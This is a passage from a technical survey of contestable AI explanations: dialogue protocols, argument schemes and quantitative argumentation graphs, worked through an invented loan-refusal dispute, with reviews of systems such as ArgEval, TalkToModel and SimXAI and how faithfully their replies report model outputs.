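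A program can check the record of the dialogue for breaches of several of these rules, so a machine can be held to them. Under one rule, neither party may stop the other from expressing doubt, so the interface must let the applicant question every claim the system makes. Another requires a party to defend its claim when asked, so after a challenge the system's next move must be a reason or a withdrawal. A party also may not present a disputed claim as agreed, so the system can check the applicant's store before it begins a sentence with "Since you missed a payment". A party whose defence fails must withdraw the claim.

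Other rules require judgement. A party's arguments must bear on the claim, its wording must be clear, and it must not distort the other side's position. Testers can use a commitment store to check that the system replied to a challenge, but they would have to read transcripts to judge whether the reply was relevant. Withdrawing a claim has little effect if the system has no power to reopen a case, since the refusal would still stand.

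Castagna and colleagues prove that the explainer wins or draws a finished EQR dialogue exactly when its opening explanation belongs to an admissible set of arguments. The term comes from a theory Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, in which arguments can attack one another. A set is admissible if no member attacks another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in return. If a loan applicant argues that the bill belonged to someone else, for example, the lender can win or draw only if it has a counter-argument that doesn't conflict with the rest of its case.

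The proof assumes that the questioner will raise every available objection. A real applicant may not know that a company can attach a bill to the wrong person, so a lender could win with an explanation that a better-informed opponent would have defeated. Castagna and colleagues also argue that an explainer's victory guarantees the transfer of understanding, but this relies on their assumption that the parties agree beforehand on the state of the world. An applicant who disputes her credit file has no such agreement with the lender.

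EQR has another drawback for the loan applicant. To prevent detours, it requires every turn by the questioner to challenge the opening explanation, so she couldn't ask a question that doesn't challenge it, such as how long she would have to wait before reapplying.

| Design | How the user can dispute a fact | How the dialogue ends | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation with examination | By asking for an argument | With a test of whether the explanation succeeded | None reported |
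| Protocol from transcripts | By starting an argument within the explanation | With an explanation, an acknowledgement or the end of an argument | 101 dialogues, 14 participants |
| Dialogue grammar | No move for this | When the user accepts or rejects the classification | 60 dialogues |
| EQR | By denying the claim or asking about it | When one party concedes or rejects, then leaves | None; its designers call for user studies |

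### Argument schemes and critical questions

A protocol can give the applicant the right to question a reason, but she still has to know which questions are worth asking. Argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument, help by providing critical questions that test an argument's weak points. McBurney and Parsons, in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols*, describe schemes as a form of default reasoning. The conclusion is accepted provisionally, and someone who wants to rely on it should first check the assumptions behind it.

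McBurney and Parsons's main example is Walton's scheme for expert opinion, in which a claim is plausibly true if an expert in the relevant field asserts it. The critical questions are how knowledgeable the expert is, whether the claim falls in the expert's field, what exactly the expert said, whether the expert is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and what evidence there is. McBurney and Parsons add the question of whether the expert stands to gain if people accept the claim. In their view, a bad answer to any of these questions is enough reason to withhold acceptance.

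The lender's reason for refusing the loan has a scheme too, although the words "because of a missed payment" leave most of it out.

1. The applicant's file records a missed payment.
2. The record is accurate.
3. People who have missed a payment are generally less likely to repay a loan.
4. So, unless something shows otherwise, the lender should count the missed payment against her.

To derive the critical questions, go through the scheme and ask how the conclusion could fail.

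| Weak point | Critical question | Who should supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Line 2 could be false | Is the record accurate? | The lender, which relies on it |
| Line 3 might not cover this kind of payment or loan | Is the record relevant? | The lender, which chose the rule |
| Line 3 holds only "generally" | Is there an exception in her case? | The applicant, who knows her circumstances |
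| Other facts could support the opposite conclusion | Does other evidence outweigh it? | Whoever relies on that evidence |

The last column is a proposal, and lenders and applicants might reasonably disagree about it. But the burden can't fall on the lender for every question. If an applicant could defeat a refusal just by asking whether an exception might apply, she could defeat any refusal. She should have to name the exception, such as a fault at her bank that stopped the payment. In return, the lender should tell her which exceptions it recognises, since she can't be expected to guess.

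The four questions lead to different remedies. If the record is wrong, the lender should delete it, and she gains 15 points. If there was an exception, the record can stay, but she shouldn't lose points for it. If missed phone bills turn out not to predict whether people repay loans, the lender has to change the scorecard for everyone. The question about other evidence is harder to answer with a scorecard, because the points already reflect the evidence it contains. She received 5 points for six years as a customer, so she would have to argue that this is too little or point to something the scorecard left out.

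Often one argument rests on another, and the critical questions then apply to the supporting argument too. McBurney and Parsons describe an epidemiologist who advises that no more than six people should meet indoors. His evidence is a computer simulation, so they treat the simulation as a second expert and ask whether it is reliable. That is a question for professional programmers, who may find that nobody tested the software properly. In the loan case, the record depends on the word of the company that reported it. The questions are then how the company identified the applicant and whether it stands to gain, since a company with an unpaid bill has an interest in finding someone to pay it.

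After their user study, the designers of the dialogue grammar proposed six critical questions of their own. These include whether the prediction is correct, how accurate the system is, and whether the source of a definition is credible. Another, what data justify a value, comes closest to the applicant's objection. The protocol they tested had no moves for asking these questions.

Quratul-ain Mahesar and Simon Parsons have written schemes for AI planning, in which a program works out a series of actions to achieve a goal. Their schemes produce arguments that justify a plan and its main elements, and the critical questions let a user ask for more information about those elements. They also designed a dialogue system around these schemes. Suppose a delivery robot plans to collect a key before going to a locked room. The argument for collecting the key would be that the robot can do so and needs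 the key to open the door. A user could ask whether the robot can reach the key, or whether the door is locked.

This method suits planning because a planning program already stores each action's requirements and effects, which it can use to answer the critical questions. A lender's scorecard gives only the number of points for a missed payment, not who reported it or what would excuse it. Someone has to collect that information and connect it to the entry before the lender's system can answer the questions.

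### The loan dispute turn by turn

The following transcript combines EQR's commitments and burden of proof with the kind of questions EQR excludes. It adds some invented details about the missed payment. The letters stand for the claims in dispute.

| Label | Claim |
|---|---|
| O | The other four entries about the applicant are right |
| R | The refusal was right |
| M | The applicant missed a payment |
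| P | A phone company reported the missed payment |
| N | The report gives her name and an address where she has lived |
| V | She left that address before anyone opened the phone account |
| T | Without the missed payment she would score 37 and pass |
| W | If the missed payment stays on file, she can pass in four months with 31 |

Both parties accept O at the start. Each row shows the two commitment stores after the turn.

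| Turn | Move | System's store | Applicant's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system states that the lender refused the loan mainly because of a missed payment, which a phone company reported | O, R, M, P | O |
| 2 | The applicant denies that she missed a payment | O, R, M, P | O, not M |
| 3 | The system defends M by stating that the report gives her name and an address where she has lived | O, R, M, P, N | O, not M |
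| 4 | She accepts that the company made such a report, but states that she had moved out before anyone opened the account, and offers her tenancy agreement | O, R, M, P, N | O, not M, P, N, V |
| 5 | The system has no answer to this, so it withdraws M and R and refers the entry to a reviewer | O, P, N | O, not M, P, N, V |
| 6 | She asks what her score would be without the entry | O, P, N | O, not M, P, N, V |
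| 7 | The system states that she would have 37 points and pass | O, P, N, T | O, not M, P, N, V |
| 8 | She asks how long she would have to wait if the reviewer kept the entry | O, P, N, T | O, not M, P, N, V |
| 9 | The system states that she could pass in four months | O, P, N, T, W | O, not M, P, N, V |
| 10 | She accepts both answers and asks to stop there | O, P, N, T, W | O, not M, P, N, V, T, W |

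At turn 4, the applicant accepts that the phone company made a report, but not that the report is true. She can do this only because the system stores P and M as separate claims. If it stored only the single claim that her file "shows a missed payment", she would have to either deny something true or concede the point in dispute.

At turn 5 the system withdraws its claim that she missed a payment, but it doesn't adopt her claim that she didn't miss one. Nobody has checked the tenancy agreement yet. The loan refusal also stands until the lender acts on the review.

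Her question at turn 8 adds nothing to her store, so her denial still stands. At turn 9, the system has to begin its reply with "if the entry stays", because it has withdrawn M and can no longer say "You missed a payment, so wait four months."

The dialogue grammar could not get past turn 2 because it has no move for denying a fact. EQR could handle the dispute up to turn 5, but the system would then concede and leave before the applicant could ask about her score or the wait. The protocol from the transcripts could accommodate the whole sequence because it allows an explanation to resume after an argument. But it has no commitment stores, so no rule would stop the system from bringing up the missed payment again at turn 9. A designer would benefit from combining EQR's commitment stores with the transcript protocol's freedom to change the subject.

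### Three ways the rules can fail

A user can keep asking "why?" forever. Suppose the applicant asks why a missed payment matters, and the system answers that people who have missed one repay less often. She can then ask why that is, why the lender trusts its figures, and why it chose the years they cover. Castagna and colleagues include a rule against repetition in EQR because a dialogue could otherwise go on without end. The rule stops the questioner from reusing an objection that the explainer has already countered, but it doesn't stop the applicant, because each of her questions is new.

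The dialogue grammar avoids the problem by limiting the questions available, though this can also block a good one. EQR would make the system concede once it had no more reasons to give. That seems too harsh for general questions, because every chain of reasons ends somewhere. A fairer rule would require the system to answer every question about the applicant's own file. On general matters, such as how the lender built its scorecard, the system could eventually say that it has no more reasons, name the people responsible and record that the applicant hasn't accepted the point. The rule against repetition should also apply to the system. In EQR it applies only to the questioner, so a lender's system could keep replying that the file lists a missed payment.

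Sometimes the user has a question that no move can express. The applicant might want to know whether the phone company has reported other people by mistake. The answer would help her judge the record, but she can't ask if the menu covers only her own file. Participants in the study of the dialogue grammar ran into similar limits. One learned that the beer's strength was "session" and couldn't find out what that meant, because the system defined features but not their values. Another wanted to return to an earlier explanation and couldn't. Someone who discussed the thyroid case wanted to see the second most likely diagnosis.

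The researchers learned about these problems because they asked for written comments. From the logs, they could tell which moves people seldom used but not which were missing, because the software allowed only moves already in the protocol. Designers should therefore let people type freely in early tests, as the *Ticket to Ride* players could. The finished system should also have a move for "something else", which sends the question to a person and records it for the next revision.

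The system can also close the dialogue before anyone has answered the objection. If the applicant denies the missed payment at turn 2 and the system thanks her for her feedback and says goodbye, the lender's log will record the conversation as completed. The study of human transcripts could mislead a designer on this point. In nearly every type of source, the most common final move was an explanation, but some of the people who received those final explanations may have given up rather than been satisfied. A system that copied this pattern would tend to end the dialogue with its own explanation.

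To prevent this, the system should compare the two stores before it closes the dialogue. If one party denies something the other asserts, or a denial is still waiting for a decision, the system must not mark the dispute as settled. The applicant should be free to leave at any time without conceding anything. Under EQR, a party is supposed to concede or reject before leaving, but people who close a browser window do neither. After turn 10, the applicant's denial is still in her store and the reviewer hasn't decided on it, so the conversation can end but the dispute stays open.

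## Calculating what a challenge changes

A dialogue protocol can record that the applicant denies the missed payment, but it doesn't calculate whether the refusal still stands. In the loan dialogue, the system calculated this by removing the entry from the scorecard and adding up the points again. This works when an objection removes an entry completely, but many objections only make an entry less believable, and many rest on facts the scorecard doesn't include, such as a tenancy agreement. An argument graph can take account of both. It is a set of arguments linked by attack, and often by support, with rules for working out which arguments survive or how strong each one is.

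### Attacks without numbers

The simplest graphs come from Dung's 1995 theory, the source of the admissible sets described earlier. Dung sets aside the content of the arguments and considers only which ones attack which. Take three from the loan dispute:

- A: The lender should refuse the loan, because the applicant missed a payment.
- B: The payment wasn't hers, because she moved out before anyone opened the phone account. (B attacks A.)
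- C: The phone company holds a contract with her signature, so the account was hers wherever she lived. (C attacks B.)

Until the company produces the contract, A and B are the only arguments. Nothing attacks B, so the set {B} is admissible. Nothing defends A against B, so the reason for the refusal fails.

C reverses this. The set {A, C} is admissible, because its members don't attack each other and C attacks B, the only argument against either of them. {B} is no longer admissible, because B doesn't attack C. {A} isn't admissible either, because A needs C to defend it against B. The largest admissible set is {A, C}, so the refusal stands again, although nobody has offered a new reason for it.

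Suppose the applicant replies that someone forged her signature (D), and the company insists that it is genuine. C and D then attack each other. This leaves two largest admissible sets, {A, C} and {B, D}, and the theory provides no reason to prefer one. The lender still has to decide, and a claim of forgery backed by a handwriting expert should count for more than a bare assertion. The theory also has no natural way to represent her income, which is a reason in her favour, or her debt, which counts against her but isn't decisive.

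### Support and strength

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework is "bipolar" because arguments can support as well as attack each other, and "quantitative" because each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, its strength before anyone considers the other arguments. A rule called a gradual semantics then calculates each argument's final strength from the base scores and links.

One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. For a graph without loops, it works as follows.

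1. Begin with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports. Their final strength is their base score.
2. Combine the attackers of the next argument into a total attack. Subtract each attacker's strength from 1, multiply the results together, and subtract the product from 1. Combine the supporters into a total support in the same way. If there are no attackers or no supporters, that total is 0.
3. If the attack is at least as large as the support, the final strength is: base − base × (attack − support).
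4. If the support is larger, the final strength is: base + (1 − base) × (support − attack).

Two attackers of strength 0.5 therefore make a total attack of 0.75, and no number of attackers can push a strength below 0.

In the loan example, the top argument in the graph is that the applicant will repay. The lender approves the loan if this argument's final score is 0.5 or more. The example and the base scores below are invented.

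| Argument | Role | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| She will repay | Claim | 0.5 |
| Income | Supports the claim | 0.6 |
| Six years as a customer | Supports the claim | 0.2 |
| Missed payment | Attacks the claim | 0.7 |
| Debt | Attacks the claim | 0.4 |
| Eight months in the job | Attacks the claim | 0.3 |

The total support is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68. The total attack is 1 − (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.874. The attack is larger by 0.194, so the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.194 = 0.403, and the lender refuses.

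The applicant objects that the record is wrong and offers her tenancy agreement. Suppose her objection has a strength of 0.9. It attacks the missed payment, not the claim, and cuts the missed payment's strength to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.07. The total attack on the claim drops to 1 − (0.93 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.609. The support now exceeds the attack by 0.071, which raises the claim's strength to 0.535, so the application is approved.

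Under the same rules, an objection reverses the refusal only if its strength is above about 0.66. Knowing this threshold helps someone decide whether to look for more evidence. These strengths are not probabilities, so a result of 0.403 doesn't mean that 40 percent of such applicants repay.

### When the graph and the model disagree

So far the graph and the scorecard agree. Both give a refusal as things stand and an approval without the missed payment. Now suppose she asks what would happen if only her short time in the job were ignored. The total attack is then 1 − (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.82, and the claim ends at 0.43. The graph still gives a refusal, but the scorecard gives her 31 points, which is a pass.

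| Entry removed | Graph | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.403, refuse | 22, refuse |
| Missed payment | 0.55, approve | 37, approve |
| Debt | 0.445, refuse | 33, approve |
| Eight months in the job | 0.43, refuse | 31, approve |

The lender decides by scorecard, so the graph is wrong. An applicant who relied on it would conclude that waiting four months was pointless. A designer who tested the graph only on the original decision and the applicant's objection would not notice the error.

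The error arises because the two methods combine reasons differently. Eight months in the job lowers the score by 9 points whatever else is on the file. In the graph, an attacker adds less when other attackers are already strong. The short job alone would be an attack of 0.3, but alongside the missed payment and the debt it raises the total attack only from 0.82 to 0.874. The graph also omits the 10 points by which every applicant's starting score exceeds the pass mark.

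In this case the designer can repair the graph exactly by adding a supporter for those 10 starting points and giving each reason worth *n* points a strength of 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The missed payment then gets 0.79, the debt 0.69 and the short job 0.61. Multiplying powers of 0.9 adds their exponents, which are the points, so the total attack exceeds the total support only when the points against her exceed the points for her. The repaired graph therefore matches the scorecard whichever entries someone removes. With every entry included, she has 35 points against her and 27 for her, and the claim ends at 0.483. Removing the short job reduces the points against her to 26, and the claim ends at 0.503.

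Few models allow such a repair. If the effect of debt depends on income, for example, no single strength for debt is right for every applicant. The graph is then an approximation, and the designer has to compare it with the model on altered cases as well as the original ones. A program can check all 32 combinations of five entries, but with hundreds of inputs it can check only a sample.

The problem disappears if the graph makes the decision itself, because there is no separate model for it to misrepresent. If the lender had used the first graph to decide, 0.43 would be the true answer to the applicant's question, and waiting wouldn't help her. The lender would instead have to show that the graph predicts repayment and that 0.7 is a fair strength for a missed payment.

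### Reading arguments from a model

The arguments for a graph can be taken almost directly from some models. In *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration*, Berman extracts them from linear additive models, which multiply each input by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. A scorecard is a simple model of this kind. Berman's example predicts whether someone is extraverted or introverted from the music they listen to.

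The method sets each input's average to zero, so a positive value means "more than average". Suppose someone likes high-energy music more than the average person does, and the coefficient for energy counts towards introversion. The preference is a datum for the claim that this person is introverted, and the coefficient supplies the warrant, that people who like high-energy music are more likely to be introverted. The argument's force is the size of the input multiplied by its coefficient. In the loan case, the missed payment would have a force of 15 points.

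Berman built this into a browser game in which players guess a stranger's personality with help from a chatbot. When a player asks "why?", the chatbot gives its strongest datum. If the player doesn't understand, it adds the warrant.

A neural network provides no such warrant. An attribution method such as LIME might report that danceability mattered most and that this person's preference for it was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would not show whether the network had learned that people with a low preference are generally introverted, or had learned a pattern combining that value with others, so the user has no rule to dispute.

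Even for a linear model, a designer should word the warrant with care. The chatbot says that "statistically" people who like high-energy music are more likely to be introverted. But a coefficient describes an input's effect when the others stay the same, and it can have the opposite sign from the overall correlation. "The model counts this towards introversion" would be safer. Berman also knew of no evidence that arguments of this kind help people make better decisions, though one plausible benefit is that a user who doubts the warrant can discount the claim.

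### When each party has its own graph

The user has reasons too, and she may rate the system's reasons differently. In the exchanges described earlier, which Rago and colleagues proposed in 2023, the machine and the user each have a private graph with their own base scores. Each receives the other's arguments but scores their strength privately, and the disagreement is resolved when their final scores are on the same side of 0.5.

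In one worked example, the machine rates a claim at 0.336 and the user rates it at 0.712. The machine then contributes an argument that the user hadn't considered. Whether it changes her mind depends on the base score she gives it, which reflects how much she trusts it. With a base score of 0.2, her rating of the claim falls only to 0.648 and the two still disagree. With a base score of 1, her rating falls to 0.432 and she comes to agree with the machine.

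She can then choose between two arguments. The stronger, at 0.6, attacks the machine's main objection to the claim. The weaker, at 0.5, supports a reason for the claim. If the machine accepts her scores, the stronger argument raises its rating of the claim to 0.42, which isn't enough to settle the disagreement, because another argument in the machine's graph supports the objection. The weaker argument raises the rating to 0.546, which is enough. A party that calculates the effect of each argument before choosing can therefore do better than one that always uses its strongest.

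Rago and colleagues tested this on randomly generated graphs and simulated 1,000 disagreements for each setting. In all the results below, the simulated user had a built-in bias against new arguments.

| How the machine argues | Base score it gives the user's arguments | Disagreements resolved | Resolved in the machine's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up to four reasons at once; the user can't reply | None | 8.6% | 100% |
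| Takes turns, choosing its strongest argument | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| Takes turns, choosing its strongest argument | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Takes turns, choosing its strongest argument | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |
| Takes turns, choosing by calculated effect | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% |

Taking turns resolved more disagreements than a fixed explanation did, and choosing arguments by their calculated effect resolved more than choosing them by strength. But the largest gains came from having the machine give more weight to the user's arguments. When it gave her arguments the maximum score, it dropped its own position in about four out of five resolved cases. A lender's system could likewise resolve many disputes by accepting every applicant's claims, including wrong ones. The simulation had no correct answers, so it can't show whether the machine was right to change its position.

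The machine in these simulations also gave every argument from the user the same base score, regardless of its quality. A real system would have to score a tenancy agreement differently from a bare denial.

### Graphs written by language models

Many decisions are based on documents and a description of the case, without a scorecard. A language model can write the arguments for these decisions. Argumentative LLMs, a method that Freedman and colleagues published in 2025, prompts a language model to write arguments for and against a claim and give each a base score. Each argument can have at most one attacker and one supporter. DF-QuAD then calculates whether the claim is accepted. A user who disagrees can change a score or add an argument, and the program recalculates the result.

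According to *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026), the method handles only yes-or-no claims, and a user's correction affects only the current case. The next similar case starts with a new graph, which may contain the same mistake. The paper's own system, ArgEval, builds general graphs in advance and uses them for every case.

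They tried it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model listed the treatments mentioned in four clinical guidelines, and the researchers kept nine. For each treatment, the model wrote a graph of arguments for and against it and attached a condition to every argument. One argument against surgery, for example, applies only if the tumour involves a part of the brain critical for functions such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of general functioning. For a new case, the model extracts the patient's details from the description. The program drops every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD scores the treatment from the rest.

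The test used 360 invented patients, covering every combination of a few ages, tumour locations and other characteristics. An oncologist helped write the rules that determined the right answers, 3,240 judgements in all. The table shows how often each method's scores matched these judgements with two fairly small language models. Each range covers different settings of the same method.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
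|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Argumentative LLMs, adapted to several treatments | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

At its best, ArgEval was as accurate as the language model alone and took much less computation to run. Even its most compute-intensive version generated less than half as much text as the model alone. But ArgEval performed very badly with its worst settings, because a fault in a general graph affects every patient.

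The measure of accuracy is also generous. A score between 0.5 and 1 counts as a match for "recommended", one between 0.25 and 0.75 for "maybe recommended", and one between 0 and 0.5 for "not recommended". If these ranges include their endpoints, a program that gave every treatment 0.5 would be counted as right every time. This may have helped the versions of ArgEval that start each treatment at 0.5, which did better than those that let the language model choose the starting score. The best versions of ArgEval also beat the plain models on a separate measure of how well the scores ranked the treatments, which doesn't have this flaw.

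To test corrections, Dejl and colleagues took a version that matched 80.1% of the answers and examined one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. For the first, a 60-gray course of radiotherapy, the graph already contained the right objection, that elderly patients usually do better with a lower dose, but the arguments on the other side outweighed it. The researchers adjusted the base scores until the treatment fell just below 0.5. For the second, surgery, the arguments were sound, but the language model hadn't applied them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The researchers rewrote the descriptions of two patient details so that the model would apply them.

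These changes raised the match to 87.8% across all the patients, or about 250 more correct judgements. That is a large gain from one patient's case, but it only brought ArgEval level with the plain model, which it beat by three judgements out of 3,240. The invented patients also varied less than real ones. A third had a tumour in the thalamus and half were 75 or older, so each fault recurred many times and one correction could fix many judgements. The researchers also knew the right answers when they made the changes, whereas a doctor who contests a recommendation may be mistaken, and her mistake would affect just as many judgements.

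### Working backwards from a result

Dejl and colleagues inspected the graph to find which scores to change. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) automate a similar task in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*. Each link in their graphs has a weight from 0 to 1, and an argument's strength is multiplied by that weight before it counts for or against another argument. The user names the strength she wants for a claim, and the program looks for link weights that produce it.

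The method first measures how sensitive the claim is to each link by changing that link's weight very slightly and recalculating. It then adjusts every weight in the direction that brings the claim closer to the target, in proportion to the weight's effect, and repeats this until the claim is close enough.

In the first version of the loan graph, every link has a weight of 1. The claim is most sensitive to the income link, but that weight is already at its maximum. The best remaining link to change is the missed payment's, which has more than three times the effect of the debt's and more than five times that of the short job's. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.34 would be enough for an approval. Changing the weights can't raise the claim's strength above 0.84, its value with every attack at 0 and every support at 1, or lower it below 0.063, its value with the reverse. Yin and colleagues prove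 that any strength between these two extremes is attainable.

The program reached its target in every test, usually within a second or two on graphs of up to 100 arguments. The densest type of graph, with about 900 links, took 12.5 seconds on average. But the graphs were random, and the target was always halfway between the extremes, so the tests don't show how well the program works for targets near either extreme. Nobody has yet tested whether users find the suggested changes helpful.

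The method assumes that the user's preferred result is right. This is reasonable for a film recommendation, where the weights represent her own tastes. In a loan dispute, either side could use it to find weights that justify the result it already wanted. It is safer to use the method there to identify which link to argue about. The applicant can use it to learn that the missed payment matters most, but she still needs a reason for lowering its weight.

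Yin and colleagues also distinguish an argument's base score, which represents how believable it is, from its link weight, which represents how relevant it is to the claim. These match two of the critical questions about the missed payment, whether the record is accurate and whether it is relevant. The loan graph combines both in a single figure of 0.7. With separate figures, the applicant's tenancy agreement could lower the base score without changing how much a missed payment counts against other applicants.

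### Keeping the calculation separate

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general design for systems of this kind. A language model generates the arguments and the links between them, and a separate program evaluates them using fixed rules. Every argument points to the passage of text it came from. When a user adds, removes or reweights an argument, the program recalculates the whole graph.

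In the paper's example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition. A doctor adds that the patient has a contraindication, which attacks the second reason. The program recalculates using fixed rules, which always give the same result for the same argument graph, and may now recommend avoiding the drug. If the language model also evaluated the arguments, the doctor couldn't be sure that her objection had caused the change, because the model might have given a different answer anyway.

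This is a good reason for the separation, but the separation protects only the final calculation. The language model still chooses the arguments and, in systems such as ArgEval, their strengths. Every version of ArgEval in the glioblastoma test used the same DF-QuAD rules, yet accuracy ranged from 44% to 88% depending on the language model and how it built the graphs. Links to sources help a user check that a guideline contains an argument, but they can't confirm a strength such as 0.7, because the guidelines don't give that number. The language model can also misstate the result when turning it back into conversation.

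Vasileiou and colleagues present a research agenda and report no experiments. They ask whether inspecting and correcting a graph takes longer than making the decision without one. It might for a doctor comparing nine treatments, with several arguments about each. A system could reduce the work by showing only the arguments whose removal would change the result.

### Who sets the strengths

Methods differ in where the numbers come from. A film recommender can take them from reviewers' votes, while Argumentative LLMs and ArgEval get them from a language model. In an argumentative exchange, each party chooses its own. None of these is an obvious choice for a loan dispute. The applicant's objection succeeds at 0.7 and fails at 0.6, and few people could explain how those two scores differ.

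Users who set the strength of their own objections have a strong incentive to choose 1, while a lender who sets it can cap every objection at 0.66. Rago and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that both parties are truthful, and leave malicious parties to future work.

Controlling the numbers isn't enough, because a user can also strengthen her case by repeating herself. Suppose the lender gives an unsupported objection 0.3. One such objection raises the claim only to 0.447, so the loan is still refused. But the applicant could write that she had moved out, that the address was out of date, that someone else lived there by then, and that the bill must have been that person's. If the system treats these as four separate objections of 0.3, DF-QuAD combines them into an attack of 0.76. The claim rises to 0.515 and she gets the loan, although she has made only one point and given no evidence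 for it. A lender could do the same by listing a missed payment, an account in arrears and a poor credit rating as three attackers when all three come from one unpaid bill.

A protocol's rule against repetition would catch an exact copy of an argument but not a paraphrase. The system should identify the evidence behind each argument and count arguments that rest on the same evidence as one. It should also assign starting strengths by the type of evidence, regardless of who offers it, using a scale fixed before the dispute begins. A phone company's unsupported report would then start no higher than an applicant's unsupported denial. No formula for combining strengths can determine which evidence deserves to succeed.

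Shared graphs such as ArgEval's need further protection because one user's edit can change the outcome for others. Someone contesting her own case should be free to add arguments to it, but a change to the general graph should go to a reviewer. Before accepting the change, the reviewer can rerun past cases to see which decisions it would reverse.

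## Keeping the answers true to the model

A system can correctly calculate what a challenge changes and still tell the user something false. The loan program might calculate that the applicant would have 37 points without the missed payment, but tell her, "Removing that entry would not be enough." An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. It can be unfaithful because the method that examines the model describes it wrongly, or because the reply misreports what the method found.

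The risk depends largely on how the system produces its replies.

| How the system produces replies | Guarantee | What can go wrong | How the fault would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fills in fixed templates | The designer wrote the words, and a calculation supplies the numbers | The template doesn't fit the question | The user gets the same reply to different questions |
| It translates the question into a command and runs it on the model | Every answer comes from a real calculation | The translation is wrong | The reply is true but answers another question |
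| A language model calls explanation tools and words the reply | The tools' outputs are real calculations | The language model picks the wrong tool, skips the tools or misreports an output | The reply differs from the log of tool outputs |
| A language model explains its own decision | None | The stated reasons had no effect on the decision | Only in tests that change the input |

A template for the loan case might read "Your largest deduction was [points] for [entry]." This wording leaves no room for an invented reason, but any mistake the designer made is repeated in every explanation. If the template reads "You missed a payment", every applicant with a missed-payment entry is told this as fact, including those who dispute it.

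### From a question to a command

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets users ask questions in their own words but answers from templates. In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients older than 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. A language model translates this into a command, written in a small programming language, to select the patients over 30, get their predictions, add 10 to each BMI and get the predictions again. A program runs the command and puts the results into a template. The diabetes model predicts the disease for 53.2% of these patients, and for 69.9% after the change. When the user later asks which features matter most "for these people", the command retrieves the last group selected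 in the conversation.

The translation is the least reliable part. Slack and colleagues tested it on questions that crowdworkers had reworded, and their best translator produced exactly the right command for 63.5% to 76.8% of them, depending on the dataset. For commands with structures that weren't in the training data, the range was 24.1% to 51.2%.

The system blocks any output that would break the rules of its programming language, so every command will run, but it may not match the user's question. If the loan applicant asked whose payment it was, no command could express her question, yet the translator could still return a valid command, such as a request for the importance of missed payments. The templates restate the group and the change the system used, so an attentive user can notice the mistake.

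TalkToModel also checks the explanation method. It computes several feature attributions, using LIME and a similar method called SHAP, then slightly alters the inputs that each one ranks highest. It normally shows the user the attribution whose top inputs change the prediction most when altered. This is a sensible safeguard, but the best of several attributions may still be poor, and testing small changes doesn't show how the model would respond to a large one.

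In the user study, 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with machine-learning training answered questions about a diabetes model, half with TalkToModel and half with a point-and-click dashboard. The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8% of those answers right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. This early result is promising for finding information. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient's prediction, which is much easier to answer than whether the prediction is right.

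### Letting a language model call the tools

More recent systems let a language model choose the calculation and write the reply. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced TalkToModel's translator and templates with a language model that can call functions, but kept the same diabetes model and explanation methods. The 11 functions come from the question bank of Liao and colleagues. Thirty people without specialist knowledge tried both versions. They got 92.1% of the questions right with the new version and 59.0% with the original, and the new version took about half as many turns per correct answer.

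The original TalkToModel did worse here than in its designers' study, where healthcare workers got about 79% right if unanswered questions count as wrong. Nguyen and colleagues included questions that took several turns to answer, and TalkToModel often loses track of what words such as "it" refer to. In both studies, the winning system's designers ran the test, so an independent comparison would be useful.

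Unlike a template, a language model can misreport a result. Nguyen and colleagues checked its replies to 71 questions against the correct function outputs. The replies were faithful to the outputs 93.6% of the time in conversations about sentiment analysis and 91.5% in conversations about heart rate. The other replies added or distorted something. As Nguyen and colleagues stress, these figures measure only how faithfully the replies report the outputs, and the outputs themselves can be misleading.

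Another gap in their design is that when the language model classifies a question as needing no function, it answers from its general knowledge. An applicant who asked how the phone company matched her to the account might get a plausible description of how phone companies usually do this that isn't based on her file.

*ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) makes the calculations easier to inspect. Its system proposes a plan listing the tools it will run and their order. The user can edit the plan before it runs and look at each tool's output afterwards. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) applies a similar method to models of energy consumption.

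Access to a model's full structure doesn't ensure a correct answer. In one of ECHO's case studies, the system could read the complete structure of a decision tree that predicted heart disease, but it missed that changing one patient's blood pressure to 110 would reverse the prediction. Running the tree revealed this. A designer should therefore have the system rerun the model for every "what if" question, even when the language model could in principle work out the answer from the structure.

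Vanbrabant and colleagues also found that the same correct plan could give a wrong answer on another run. They suggest keeping a person involved so that the language model can try again until the answer is satisfactory. Nguyen and colleagues object that any plausible answer is likely to satisfy the user. They are right when the user can't check the answer herself, as with the applicant, who can't tell the true reason for her refusal from a reasonable-sounding one.

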